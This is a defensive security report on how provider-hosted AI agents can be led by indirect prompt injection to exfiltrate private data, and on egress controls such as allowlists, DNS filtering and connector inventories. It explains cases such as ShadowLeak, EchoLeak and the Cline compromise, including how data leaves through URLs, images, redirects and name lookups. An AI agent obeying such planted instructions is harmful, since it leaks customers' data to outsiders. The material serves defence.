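# Network controls against data theft from AI agents that run on a provider's servers

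## How an agent can be made to send out private data

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser, a code runner or an email account. Many agents run on the servers of the company that sells them, the provider. The customer, meaning the person or organisation whose data the agent works on, gives the agent a task and receives an answer. An outsider who influences the agent while it works may be able to make it hand over the customer's data. Network controls are one defence against this. They restrict where the agent can send requests and what those requests can contain, to keep private data from leaving even after an outsider has misled the agent.

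An employee might ask an assistant to summarise the week's email and use the web to check any facts the messages mention. The assistant reaches the company mailbox through a connector, a link that lets an agent read or write in another service. It opens web pages with a server-side tool, in this case a browser that runs on the provider's servers. The browser's traffic never crosses the employer's network, so the employer cannot see it.

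One of the week's messages comes from a stranger and includes text telling the assistant to look up something private elsewhere in the mailbox and include it in a request to a website that the stranger controls. This is prompt injection, in which text placed in content the agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Security writers call the injection indirect when, as here, the attacker never talks to the agent but leaves text where the agent will find it. If the assistant obeys, the private item arrives at the stranger's web server. Moving private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration. The summary the employee receives may look entirely normal.

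OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers wrote to make ChatGPT submit an employee's name and address to an outside destination. They disguised it as a dull follow-up about a staff restructuring, and reported it to OpenAI in 2025. When the user asked ChatGPT for research on the day's emails, the attack worked in half of the tests.

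### Why a model follows a stranger's text

Developers have largely fixed a similar weakness in older software, called SQL injection. An attacker types a database command into a form field, and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the user's input to the database separately, so that the database can never treat it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models don't allow a similar fix. A model receives the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it predicts the next token from all of them. He therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way developers can eliminate SQL injection.

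Model developers mark each stretch of text in that sequence with a role, such as "user" or "tool output", and train the model to give tool output less authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether a model's internal activity follows those labels. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a small classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. When the researchers labelled user-style text as tool output, the classifier rated it about 88 percent user and 9 percent tool output in one model, so the style had outweighed the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent exfiltrate data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the classifier found the least role confusion to 70 percent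 where it found the most.

An agent can treat an email that sounds like the employee as having some of the employee's authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful but are not a hard security boundary. Filtering incoming text is also difficult, and OpenAI compares it to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

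Training has still made attacks much harder. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, every attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed across 129 browser test scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic's technical report on Opus 5 lists prompt injection as the area that improved most in the company's agent safety tests. However, a fixed set of scenarios is weaker evidence about attackers who adapt, and Ye and colleagues point to earlier work in which human testers almost always broke models that had near-perfect benchmark scores. In a post about its browser extension running on the older Opus 4.5, Anthropic called even a 1 percent success rate a meaningful risk. An attacker can send the same email to thousands of mailboxes for almost nothing,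 so a small failure rate yields a steady number of victims.

### Three conditions for theft

The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection in 2022, has given the most widely usable account of when it leads to theft. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions:

- the agent has access to private data;
- it reads untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could have supplied;
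- it can communicate outward in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.

The mailbox assistant meets all three conditions. The mailbox alone meets the first two, because it holds the company's correspondence and accepts messages from anyone who knows the address. The browser meets the third. Willison interprets this third condition broadly to include any tool that can call another service, load an image or show the user a link to click, since each of these can pass information to an outsider.

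This kind of theft fails if any one of the three conditions is missing. The mailbox assistant needs the first two to do its job. It cannot summarise the mailbox without access to it, and if it ignored every message from outside the company, it would miss much of what the employee wants to know. The third condition is easier to restrict, because the assistant can check a few facts without being free to contact every site on the internet. Willison lists 17 reported weaknesses of this type from April 2023 to June 2025, in products that include ChatGPT, Slack, Google's NotebookLM and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and observes that the companies promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent out.

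Egress filtering restricts that route through rules on which outbound requests may leave a network or runtime (the environment where the agent's tools run). One form is a domain allowlist, which lists the only sites an agent may contact. Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects content for sensitive data and blocks or reports its transfer.

All of them remove only the third condition. Even with a perfect outbound filter, the assistant can still access the mailbox and read the stranger's message, and it may still follow its instructions. It could delete correspondence or give the employee a false summary without sending anything to an outside site. Data can also leave through channels other than the browser. In one of Willison's examples, an email asks an assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages to the attacker. Those messages would leave through the mail connector, so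 a rule about which websites the browser may open would not apply to them. A complete list of the ways data can leave an agent has to include every connector that can send, share or publish.

### The confused deputy

The stranger in the example has no password but breaks no access rule, because the request to the mailbox service comes from an assistant that is allowed to read the mail. In computer security this is called a confused deputy problem, a name that dates from 1988, when Norm Hardy, an operating system designer, described a mishap at the computing company Tymshare.

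A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority steers into misusing it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, which a company's customers shared. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there, but the company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learnt the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the place to put some optional output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records. According to Hardy, the compiler drew authority from both the user and its own licence, and had no way to keep the two apart.

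Hardy proposed solving the problem with capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would have given the compiler a token for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have had no token for it. David C doubts that a comparable fix exists for language models, which the article calls "inherently confusable", since a model cannot reliably identify whom it is acting for. The article recommends limiting what the model can do by putting fixed, non-AI safeguards around it. It also cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to the level of any party whose information it processes. Applied strictly, the rule would limit the mailbox assistant to what the stranger could do once it had opened the stranger's email, which would be safe but would prevent the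 assistant from finishing most of its work.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Fifteen years before Hardy's article, Butler Lampson of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center asked a question closer to the customer's own. Can a customer use a service on private data and be sure that the service does not pass the data on? *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers programs on a shared computer, where one program, the customer, calls another, the service, and the suspected recipient is the service's owner. Lampson observed that a service can injure its customer in two ways. It can do the work badly, which leaves the wrong output as evidence, or it can leak the data, which generally leaves no sign, as with the employee who received a tidy summary but whose document was stolen.

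Lampson's simplest answer was total isolation, under which the service may call no other program. He called this rule quite impractical and offered a looser one, under which a confined program may call another program only if the customer trusts that program or it is also confined. For an agent, the rule would cover each connector and website it contacts. Information could still leak through a legitimate output. Lampson's example was the bill for the service, which might hold a few bits or tens of bits. Information could also leak through a covert channel, a route that nobody intended for carrying information, such as a program's effect on the load of a shared machine. Blocking every such route may take too many resources, so Lampson suggested limiting how much each channel can carry when the customer can accept some leakage.

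The roles are different with AI agents. The thief is usually an outsider, and the provider acts as what Lampson called the supervisor, the system software that enforces confinement and that the customer has to trust. When the browser runs on the provider's servers, the customer depends on the provider both to perform the service and to confine it.

### Observed attacks and researchers' demonstrations

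Much of the published evidence comes from demonstrations, in which researchers attack a product to show that it is vulnerable. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days, with Anthropic's Claude for Chrome among the targets. The restructuring email that OpenAI reproduced is another example. There is less evidence of attacks carried out by real attackers.

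The clearest case so far involves the coding assistant Cline. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes an unknown actor who reportedly used prompt injection against an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, that sorted incoming reports for the Cline project on the code-hosting site GitHub. Together with a weakness in the project's build system, this gave the attacker credentials for publishing Cline's software. On 17 February 2026 someone used a still-valid credential to release an unauthorised version, which installed a separate AI agent called OpenClaw on users' machines. Cline withdrew its support for the release and revoked the credential the same day, and said that OpenClaw was not malicious. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads over eight hours, though the number of machines affected may differ. The case shows that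 an outsider's text can lead to stolen credentials and an unauthorised software release, but it does not show theft through a provider's browser, because the agent worked inside the project's own automated workflow.

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub reports, proposed code changes and comments for text that agents receive but people cannot see on the page. They found 43 attacks on other parties' agents, or about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted the agents that project maintainers use to sort reports, review code or run automated checks, and one in five named the target's real tools or output fields, a sign that the attacker had studied the project first. When the researchers replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them. They defined an attack by its victim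 rather than its author's motive, so some of the 43 could be the work of curious testers.

Planted instructions are common on the open web, but few are meant to steal data. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) reports 12,075 confirmed injections in a sample of 1.2 billion web addresses and about 3,300 more found through two internet-scanning services. Site operators had placed four fifths of the injections in the web address sample. Of all the injections, roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems and another 3,000 to identify AI visitors. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, compliance with the injected instructions never exceeded 8 percent, but the trials tested page summaries, not agents holding private data. Google ran a similar search and reported in April 2026 that it had found only a few attempts at data theft,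 all crude. But its count of malicious injections of every type rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026.

Some of the people planting these texts are after money. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page with hidden text meant to make an automated advertising reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such a trick working on a reviewer in actual use. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found sites with hidden text designed to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

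None of these searches covers private email, the route in the mailbox example. The best evidence about that route comes from criminal marketplaces. *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 report by the email security company Proofpoint, describes sellers on closed forums who offer tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with injected instructions, at prices from about $150 a month. Some of the samples try to make an agent upload financial data. Proofpoint had not yet seen criminals use hidden text in email regularly or on a large scale. It guesses that deceiving people still works well enough that most criminals have little reason to change their methods.

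## Where an agent's requests leave and who can see them

A security team can restrict only the requests it knows about and can block, so before choosing controls it needs an inventory of every kind of request the agent can make, where each kind leaves from, and who can see or block it. The company's own network log is a poor place to start because, when an employee asks the mailbox assistant for a summary, the log shows an encrypted connection to the provider but not the assistant's visits to the mailbox or web pages.

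The provider's administration settings are a better starting point because they list the tools and connectors that are switched on. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI connectors, compared five widely used workplace AI products and found that all of them let administrators control connectors, but in different places and at different levels of detail. A company that uses two of these products therefore has to collect two lists.

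### Five kinds of request

In the table below, "content" means the data a request carries, including anything in the web address after the site name. A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created.

| Request | Where it leaves from | Who sees the destination | Who sees the content | Who can block it |
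|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's browser or search tool opens a page | The provider's servers | The provider and the site | The provider and the site | The provider; the customer, only through settings the provider offers; the site |
| A program in the provider's code runner contacts a site | The provider's servers | The provider and the site | The provider and the site | The provider; the customer, only through settings the provider offers; the site |
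| The provider's cloud calls a connector | The provider's servers, and then possibly the connected service's own suppliers | The provider and the connected service; the customer, through their logs | The provider, the connected service and any supplier it uses; the customer, as far as the logs include it | The provider; the customer's administrator, by switching off the connector or one of its actions; the connected service |
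| The agent calls a tool server that the customer hosts | The provider's servers for the call; the customer's network for anything the tool server then sends | The provider for the call; the customer for the call and what follows | The provider for the call and the reply; the customer for everything | The provider for the call; the customer at every stage |
| The user's browser loads an image or link from the agent's answer | The user's device | The site; the customer's gateway or device monitoring; the provider, which can read the address in the answer | The site; the provider, in the answer; the customer's gateway, if it decrypts the traffic | The customer; the provider, by not displaying the image or link |

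Customers can see the least about requests from an agent's browser and code runner. The operator of a website can sometimes recognise an agent's visit even when the user's employer has no record of it. OpenAI identifies itself as "ChatGPT-User" when it fetches a page to answer a user's question, and Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists a directory of keys that sites can use to verify that agent's signed requests.

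Buying the agent through another cloud company may not change where its requests leave from. According to Anthropic's *IP 地址*, the Chinese edition of its list of network addresses, customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud send their own requests to an Amazon address, but Claude's web searches, page fetches and connector calls still leave from Anthropic's address ranges.

The code runner needs its own row because a program can contact a site without using the browser, and a rule for the browser may not cover those requests. The code runner may also send requests from different IP addresses. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* lists one set of addresses for ChatGPT's connectors and another for Codex cloud, OpenAI's hosted coding agent, which connects to services such as GitHub.

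Connectors are easy to misclassify in an inventory because the app doesn't show where their calls originate. Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* explains that Claude calls remote connectors from Anthropic's cloud, even when the user is working in the desktop or mobile app. Tool servers that the user has set up locally in the desktop app use the computer's own network. Two tools in the same window can therefore send data out by different routes, and the company's gateway can monitor only the local server's traffic.

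The provider can see what passes through a connector. Anthropic records everything Claude sends to a connector's tools and everything they return. Anthropic does not forward the user's network address or user ID, so the connector's operator can identify individuals only if they sign in. Employees may also sign in to a connector with a personal account while using Claude through their company account. An inventory entry should therefore record the account as well as the service, because the name of a file-storage service does not show whether the files are the company's or an employee's private ones.

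A connector may also pass data to other services. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* assessed all 7,517 tools in the 487 connectors then in Claude's directory, and judged that 189 of the connectors were highly likely to send requests to a second AI service. For example, a search of meetings through Zoom's connector could pass the query to any of twelve suppliers. PromptArmor estimated what the tools were likely to do and does not report observing the traffic, so the count does not prove that any data was sent, but it is a reason to ask a connector's operator where data goes.

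Some customers run a service that the agent needs to reach, such as a database behind a firewall. They can set the firewall to admit the provider's published addresses, but this also admits agents working for other customers. Anthropic shares its outbound range across its services and offers no dedicated addresses for individual organisations. OpenAI likewise warns that its ranges identify its network, not a particular user or workspace. The service therefore still has to verify who is calling.

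Hosting the tool server gives the customer the most control. The agent's calls arrive at a machine the customer runs, so the customer can record or refuse them, and any requests the tool server then makes must cross the customer's network. The machine does not have to be open to the internet. With OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel*, a program inside the customer's network opens an outbound connection to OpenAI, collects waiting calls and returns the replies. But each reply goes to the provider's cloud, and an agent that also has a browser could send the contents on from there without the customer seeing where they went.

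### ShadowLeak

In 2025 the security company Radware found a flaw, which it named ShadowLeak, that could leak a company's data in a way the company would have had almost no way to see. It affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode in which an agent works through many sources to write a report, when a user had connected it to Gmail and allowed it to browse the web.

The attack worked like the stranger's email in the mailbox example. The attacker hid instructions in the email's formatting, and the agent followed them when the user later asked Deep Research to summarise or research the inbox, even if the user had never opened the email. The agent sent the stolen details to the attacker's server by opening a web address that contained them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* reports that ChatGPT neither asked the user to confirm the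 request nor displayed anything about it.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) gives names, addresses and sensitive internal information as examples of what could leak. A simple version of the attack worked about half the time. The researchers refined it through long trial and error until, according to Infosecurity Magazine, it worked every time. Radware demonstrated the attack only against Gmail but considered any source connected to Deep Research to be at risk. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* notes that Deep Research could also connect to Google Drive, Outlook, Microsoft Teams, GitHub and other services.

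Radware (2025) reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June. OpenAI fixed it in early August and notified Radware on 3 September. Radware made it public on 18 September. The flaw stayed open for about seven weeks after the report, and customers learned of it about six weeks after the fix. Radware confirmed that the attack no longer worked but did not explain in its advisory what OpenAI changed.

Companies could not have caught the leak with their usual tools, because only one of the connections involved crossed their networks. The attacker's email went to Google's servers. OpenAI's servers read the mailbox there and sent the stolen details straight to the attacker. The company's network carried only the conversation between the employee's browser and ChatGPT. A company that decrypted this traffic would have found an ordinary question and report. An allowlist on the company's gateway would have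 permitted ChatGPT, which the employee was entitled to use, and could not have blocked the attacker's site, because the request to that site never passed through the gateway. Monitoring software on the employee's laptop would have found nothing unusual, because it covers only that laptop's programs, files and connections.

Radware, which sells protection for AI agents, called such leaks nearly impossible for the affected organisation to detect. That is fair for the organisation's own network, but some evidence could have existed elsewhere. The attacker's email would have stayed in the mailbox unless someone deleted it. Google could have recorded the agent's visits to the mailbox, but those would have looked much like the visits needed for a genuine summary. The outgoing request could have appeared only in OpenAI's records and the attacker's. Radware described a demonstration and reported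 no actual thefts. This is weak evidence that none took place, because a victim would have been unlikely to notice.

### Leaks through the user's browser

Radware called ShadowLeak a service-side leak to distinguish it from earlier client-side leaks, in which the data left from the user's own device. Its examples of client-side leaks were AgentFlayer, which the security company Zenity demonstrated, and EchoLeak, which Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In this type of attack, the agent's answer includes an image whose web address contains the private data. The user's browser or app sends the data to the attacker when it requests the image. A link can leak data in the same way, but normally only if the user clicks on it.

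If the employee is on the company's network, this request passes through the company's gateway. The company can usually see the name of the site there. To see the full address, and any data in it, the company needs TLS inspection, which decrypts web traffic at a proxy so that software can examine it. The company can then block the request or find it in the gateway's log afterwards. It can do neither if the employee reads the answer on a personal phone over a mobile connection.

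The provider can stop a client-side leak earlier, because the address is in the agent's answer before the answer reaches the user. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes controls that block links to untrusted destinations. Either the customer's gateway or the provider's service can stop this kind of leak, whereas only the provider's service could stop ShadowLeak. However, a gateway blocks only what its rules forbid, and EchoLeak sent its data through a Microsoft Teams address that company allowlists permitted.

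Some connectors need an entry in both categories. A ChatGPT app can display an interactive panel, such as a form or a chart, inside a conversation. When the agent uses the app's tools, the call leaves from OpenAI's servers, but the panel runs in the user's copy of ChatGPT and can make requests from there. By default, OpenAI limits the panel to the addresses the app has declared, and it reviews requests for wider access. A customer who is unsure where a tool's requests leave from can direct the tool to a harmless page on the customer's own server and check which network the request comes from.

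### How an inventory goes stale

The company that operates a connector can change it after a customer has approved it. According to the headline of a July 2026 article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, the permissions of a third of Claude and ChatGPT connectors had changed within six weeks (Antipov, 2026, *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?*).

The figures come from PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, which describes something broader. PromptArmor monitored connectors on both products from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and recorded changes to their tools, instructions, permissions and network addresses. Of 2,517 connectors, 931 (37 percent) changed in at least one of these ways. The changes included:

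- 1,686 new tools on existing connectors;
- 1,127 rewritten tool descriptions, which influence when the agent uses a tool;
- 664 tools that changed what information they accept;
- 283 connectors that began adding their own instructions to what the model reads;
- 86 new permission scopes, the specific permissions that a connector requests when a user links an account;
- 50 connectors that changed the network addresses they communicate through;
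- 21 read-only connectors that gained tools for creating, editing or deleting content.

The headline therefore overstated how many connectors had changed permissions in the strict sense. Even if each of the 86 new scopes had gone to a different connector, only about 3 percent of connectors would have gained one. The actual share was lower because a few connectors gained many scopes. Slack's connector went from 1 scope to 34, and Dropbox's from none to 8.

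The 37 percent figure probably understates how many connectors would change over a full six weeks. PromptArmor describes the connectors as already live, but its charts show only 1,442 across the two products in early May, so many of the 2,517 must have joined during the study and had less time to change. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells a service that tracks such changes.

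Even so, the number of new permission scopes is a poor guide to leak risk, because a connector can gain a new way to send data out without requiring a new permission. Some of the 21 formerly read-only connectors gained tools that communicate with outsiders, for instance by email. Google Drive's connector gained tools for sharing and uploading files. Over the same period, Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24, and the number that could write rose from 3 to 10, so an administrator who had approved it in May would have had an inaccurate entry for it by July.

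Changes to existing tools can also increase the amount of data that leaves. PromptArmor gives the example of a tool that once asked for an email address and now asks for a name, postal address and phone number. A connector called Aleph began instructing agents to submit feedback whenever one of its tools returned a poor result. That feedback could include sensitive data the user was working on, which would then leave without an attacker's involvement.

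Providers change their own products too. According to Xcelcor's *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026), Microsoft announced on 1 December that Microsoft 365 Copilot's connectors to outside services, which had been read-only, could now create, change and delete content. By default, Copilot asks the user before each change, but the user can choose to always allow a particular tool. A November inventory that listed these connectors as read-only became wrong even though the customer had changed nothing.

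Network addresses also go out of date. Anthropic's *IP addresses* lists two outbound ranges for ordinary internet addresses. Anthropic's setup instructions for network administrators give only one, but direct readers to the list. The list also names five retired addresses that customers should remove from their firewalls. OpenAI advises customers to download its ranges regularly and update their rules automatically.

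Administrators can stop some of these changes from taking effect unnoticed. In ChatGPT, enabling all of an app's read and write actions also turns on a setting that automatically enables any the app adds later. An administrator can instead block new actions until someone has reviewed them. Such review matters most when the agent acts without asking for approval. Claude's Research mode, for example, can use connector tools without further approval, and Anthropic advises users to disable any tools that can write to outside services before using Research with custom connectors.

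Blocking new actions doesn't catch an existing tool that starts to request more data or send it to a different address. To detect such changes, the customer needs a dated copy of each connector's tools, descriptions, inputs, permissions and addresses to compare with the current version. PromptArmor suggests using a connector's past rate of change to estimate how likely it is to change again. A customer with limited time could check the fastest-changing connectors most often, along with any that can send, share or publish.

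## Limiting which sites an agent may contact

A domain allowlist on OpenAI's browser would have blocked the request to the researchers' server in the ShadowLeak demonstration, even though the planted email had misled the agent. The filter that enforces the list has to be on the request's path. For a server-side tool, that path runs through the provider's own servers or a network that the provider routes the tool's traffic through. In many products, the customer can therefore only fill in a list that the provider enforces.

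A list of forbidden sites gives much weaker protection than a list of permitted ones, because an attacker can register a new domain that isn't on the list yet. It still helps as a second layer, since an administrator can use it to block a site that a user might otherwise approve.

### How the filter reaches a decision

Suppose an agent tries to open a page of public documentation. A well-built filter handles the request in five steps:

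1. It starts from refusal. The agent cannot reach a site that has no entry, and an empty list blocks everything. If a site is on both the permitted and the forbidden list, the ban wins.
2. It compares the host name, the part of the address that identifies the site, with the entries. An entry can cover one exact name or a name and all its subdomains, and the wider form may admit sites that nobody has reviewed.
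3. It resolves the name, which means looking up the numeric address of the machine behind it. It should refuse a permitted name that leads to a private address, since the agent could otherwise reach internal systems.
4. It checks redirects. A website can answer a request by sending the visitor to a different address. The filter must treat that address as a new request and start again from the first step, or refuse to follow it.
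5. It logs the host name, the time, the agent's session and the decision, for permitted requests as well as refused ones.

AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* describes a working version for AgentCore, Amazon's cloud service for running agents, which includes a hosted browser and code runner. The customer places these tools in a private part of its own Amazon network, with no direct route to the internet, and sends their traffic through a firewall. The firewall lets each connection open, reads the name of the requested site, and drops the connection if the name matches no entry on the list of permitted sites. One log records blocked connections. Another records basic details of the traffic, which the customer also needs because a leak through a permitted site would not appear in the first log.

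### Checks at the name lookup, the proxy and the tool

An operator can enforce the list when the agent's runtime looks up a domain name, when the connection reaches a proxy or firewall, or inside the tool. Each check misses something that another catches.

Before connecting to a site by name, the runtime sends the name to a resolver, a server that translates host names into numeric addresses. Configuring the resolver to translate only listed names stops most unwanted requests before they begin. It also blocks a kind of leak that a web filter misses. A lookup can travel onward to a name server that the domain's owner controls, so the name itself can carry data out even if the agent never opens a page. ChatGPT's code runner had a weakness of this kind because its name lookups remained open until February 2026.

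A lookup filter does not stop a program from connecting directly to a numeric address it already has, but a proxy or firewall can catch that connection. When traffic is encrypted, the firewall in AWS's design can read the site name, which the browser sends unencrypted at the start of the connection, but not the rest of the address or the content. AWS acknowledges that software could get past this firewall by misstating the name, and recommends adding a lookup filter or rules based on numeric addresses. This risk matters more for a code runner than for a browser, because the agent writes the program that makes the request.

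The tool itself has the most information about a request. A browser tool can check the complete address and every redirect before it sends anything. But its checks cover only its own requests, so a program in the code runner can bypass them.

Filtering only web requests is also incomplete, because programs can send data through email, file transfer and remote login protocols. The default must therefore be to block all outbound traffic except web requests to the listed sites.

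### Why NVIDIA's red team requires egress control

NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, treats outbound filtering as mandatory for coding agents. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* requires only two other controls, blocking the agent from writing to files outside its working folder and from changing configuration files anywhere.

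The team's reason is that open network access makes an attacker's job much easier. If an agent can contact any site, planted text may be enough to make it send out passwords or source code, or open a remote shell, which lets the attacker run commands on the machine. Limiting which sites the agent can contact means the attacker needs another flaw to do either.

NVIDIA also explains that a filter inside the agent's software is not enough, because it can inspect a command before it runs but cannot see or control what other programs do once the command starts them. Attackers often exploit this by using an approved tool to reach a restricted one. NVIDIA therefore recommends that the operating system enforce the limits on every process in the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent's programs run. For network traffic, it recommends narrow allowlists and name lookups only through trusted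 resolvers. A trusted resolver helps only if it also blocks suspicious names, since an ordinary resolver forwards every lookup.

NVIDIA recommends that an agent ask the user every time before contacting an unlisted site and never store the answer, because an attacker could later exploit a legitimate approval. NVIDIA also warns that people who receive many such requests start approving them without reading. A good list of allowed sites reduces the number of requests. An agent working unattended on a provider's servers may have nobody to ask, in which case the filter should block the connection.

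NVIDIA wrote this guidance mainly for agents on developers' own machines, where the agent can often reach private keys and passwords. The same argument applies to a provider's code runner, which also executes whatever the agent writes, although what an attacker could steal there depends on which files and credentials the customer has supplied. The guidance is based on the team's experience and gives no figures for how many attacks each control stopped. NVIDIA also warns that secrets the agent can reach remain a risk even behind a network filter, and recommends giving the agent only the credentials its current task needs.

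### Settings in current products

OpenAI's Codex cloud has a separate network setting for each environment, the prepared workspace in which a task runs. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, internet access is either off or on. A user who turns it on can leave it unrestricted or limit it to a list of allowed sites. The list starts either empty or with a preset of sites that developers commonly use to download software components, and the user can add to it.

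The user can also limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the three methods that programs normally use to read from a site. This stops ordinary uploads, but an agent can still put private data in the address of a page it opens, as happened in the ShadowLeak attack.

PromptArmor explains that Codex cloud by default has internet access while an environment starts up, for example to install packages, but not while the agent works. A malicious package could therefore leak any credentials present during start-up. Willison thought this default sensible in June 2025 and reproduced OpenAI's warning to users who turned access on, which mentioned prompt injection and the exfiltration of code or secrets. PromptArmor warns that researchers have demonstrated leaks through sites on the preset list of allowed sites, and that these attacks still worked when it published its guide.

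OpenAI's managed policy for its own use of Codex permits expected sites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI also restricts Codex's web search to pages in its cache, so reading a page does not send a live request to the site's owner. Cached search is a useful alternative to a long allowlist for an agent that only needs to read public pages.

Cloud sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have a default allowlist of sites. A user who needs other sites can configure an environment that permits them. The environment a session uses depends on how it starts. A thread in a project uses the one in the project's settings. A session started from the command line uses the one the user has chosen or, if the user hasn't chosen one, normally the one Anthropic hosts. A customer who tightens one environment should therefore check that the agent's sessions run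 in it.

With AgentCore, the customer writes the list and builds the filter. The design that AWS describes works only if the customer places the tools inside its own Amazon network and routes their traffic through the firewall. One firewall can then cover both the browser and the code runner. AWS admits several limits:

- By default, the firewall cannot inspect encrypted requests or replies.
- A firewall that several networks share filters only traffic from its own network until the customer changes a setting, so an agent elsewhere may bypass the list.
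- New rules take a few minutes to take effect.

These products also differ in who can widen the list. In Codex cloud, the user who creates an environment can choose unrestricted access. In the AWS design, the firewall's administrator controls the list and need not be the agent's user. NVIDIA recommends company-wide bans that individual users cannot override. Before relying on a provider's allowlist, a customer should find out whether an administrator can lock it.

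### A list for an agent that reads support tickets

In this example, an agent reads a company's support tickets and checks proposed answers against the public documentation for Amazon Web Services (AWS). The company rents its ticket system from a supplier that gives each customer its own subdomain, here `acme.tickets.example`. Most of the other candidate entries in the table come from AWS's sample list or its troubleshooting advice. An entry with a leading dot also covers subdomains.

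| Possible entry | Why someone might add it | What it permits | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `acme.tickets.example` | The agent reads tickets there | Reading the company's tickets, and posting replies if the agent's account can write | Add, with a read-only account |
| `.tickets.example` | It is shorter and covers the same site | Contact with every ticket site the supplier hosts, including one that an attacker rents | Leave out |
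| `.docs.aws.amazon.com` | The agent checks answers there | Reading Amazon's documentation | Add |
| `.awsstatic.com` | Some documentation pages load files from it | Loading files that Amazon serves for its own pages | Add only if pages fail without it |
| `.cloudfront.net` | Some documentation pages load files from it | Contact with sites that any customer of Amazon's content delivery network has set up | Leave out, or add the exact host name |
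| `.amazonaws.com` | Some agents use Amazon's cloud services | Contact with public storage and programs belonging to any Amazon customer | Leave out |
| `.stackoverflow.com` | Programmers answer technical questions there | Reading text from any member of the public, and posting if the agent has an account | Leave out unless the task needs it |
| `.pypi.org` and `.pythonhosted.org` | A code runner installs Python packages from them | Downloading packages that anyone can publish | Leave out, because this agent runs no code |

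The finished list has two entries, and AWS suggests adding a third, `cloudfront.net`, if the documentation pages do not load fully. AWS warns that `.amazonaws.com` is broad and suggests private connections to its services instead. It gives no such warning about `cloudfront.net`, although that domain also serves content for unrelated customers. Someone fixing a broken page could easily add it without noticing that an attacker can rent space there too.

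The ticket site needs the most care even though it belongs to the company. Anyone who can open a ticket can plant text in it, and the ticket system sends replies to the person who opened it. If the agent can reply, an attacker could receive private data through an approved site. A read-only account prevents this. If the agent reads tickets through a connector, the browser may not need the ticket site on its list, and the administrator should remove write access from the connector instead.

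The documentation site is safer because Amazon receives the requests. A misled agent could still put private data in the address of a documentation page, but the data would end up in Amazon's records, which an outside attacker could not normally read.

### Approved sites that pass data to someone else

Data sent to a site on the allowlist can still reach someone who would misuse it. A permitted site may redirect visitors elsewhere, host files for thousands of unrelated customers, or publish whatever people type into it. Some sites fetch other addresses on request, such as to preview a link or search for an image. The filter can check the agent's request to the permitted site, but not the request that the site then makes.

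Microsoft 365 Copilot has leaked data in this way more than once. The EchoLeak attack sent data out through an image in Copilot's answer, putting at risk the emails and internal files that Copilot could read for an employee. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains why Microsoft's control against such images failed. The page displaying Copilot's answers had a content security policy, which lists the sites from which a browser may load images and other material. The attacker's site was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service fetched the attacker's address on the browser's behalf.

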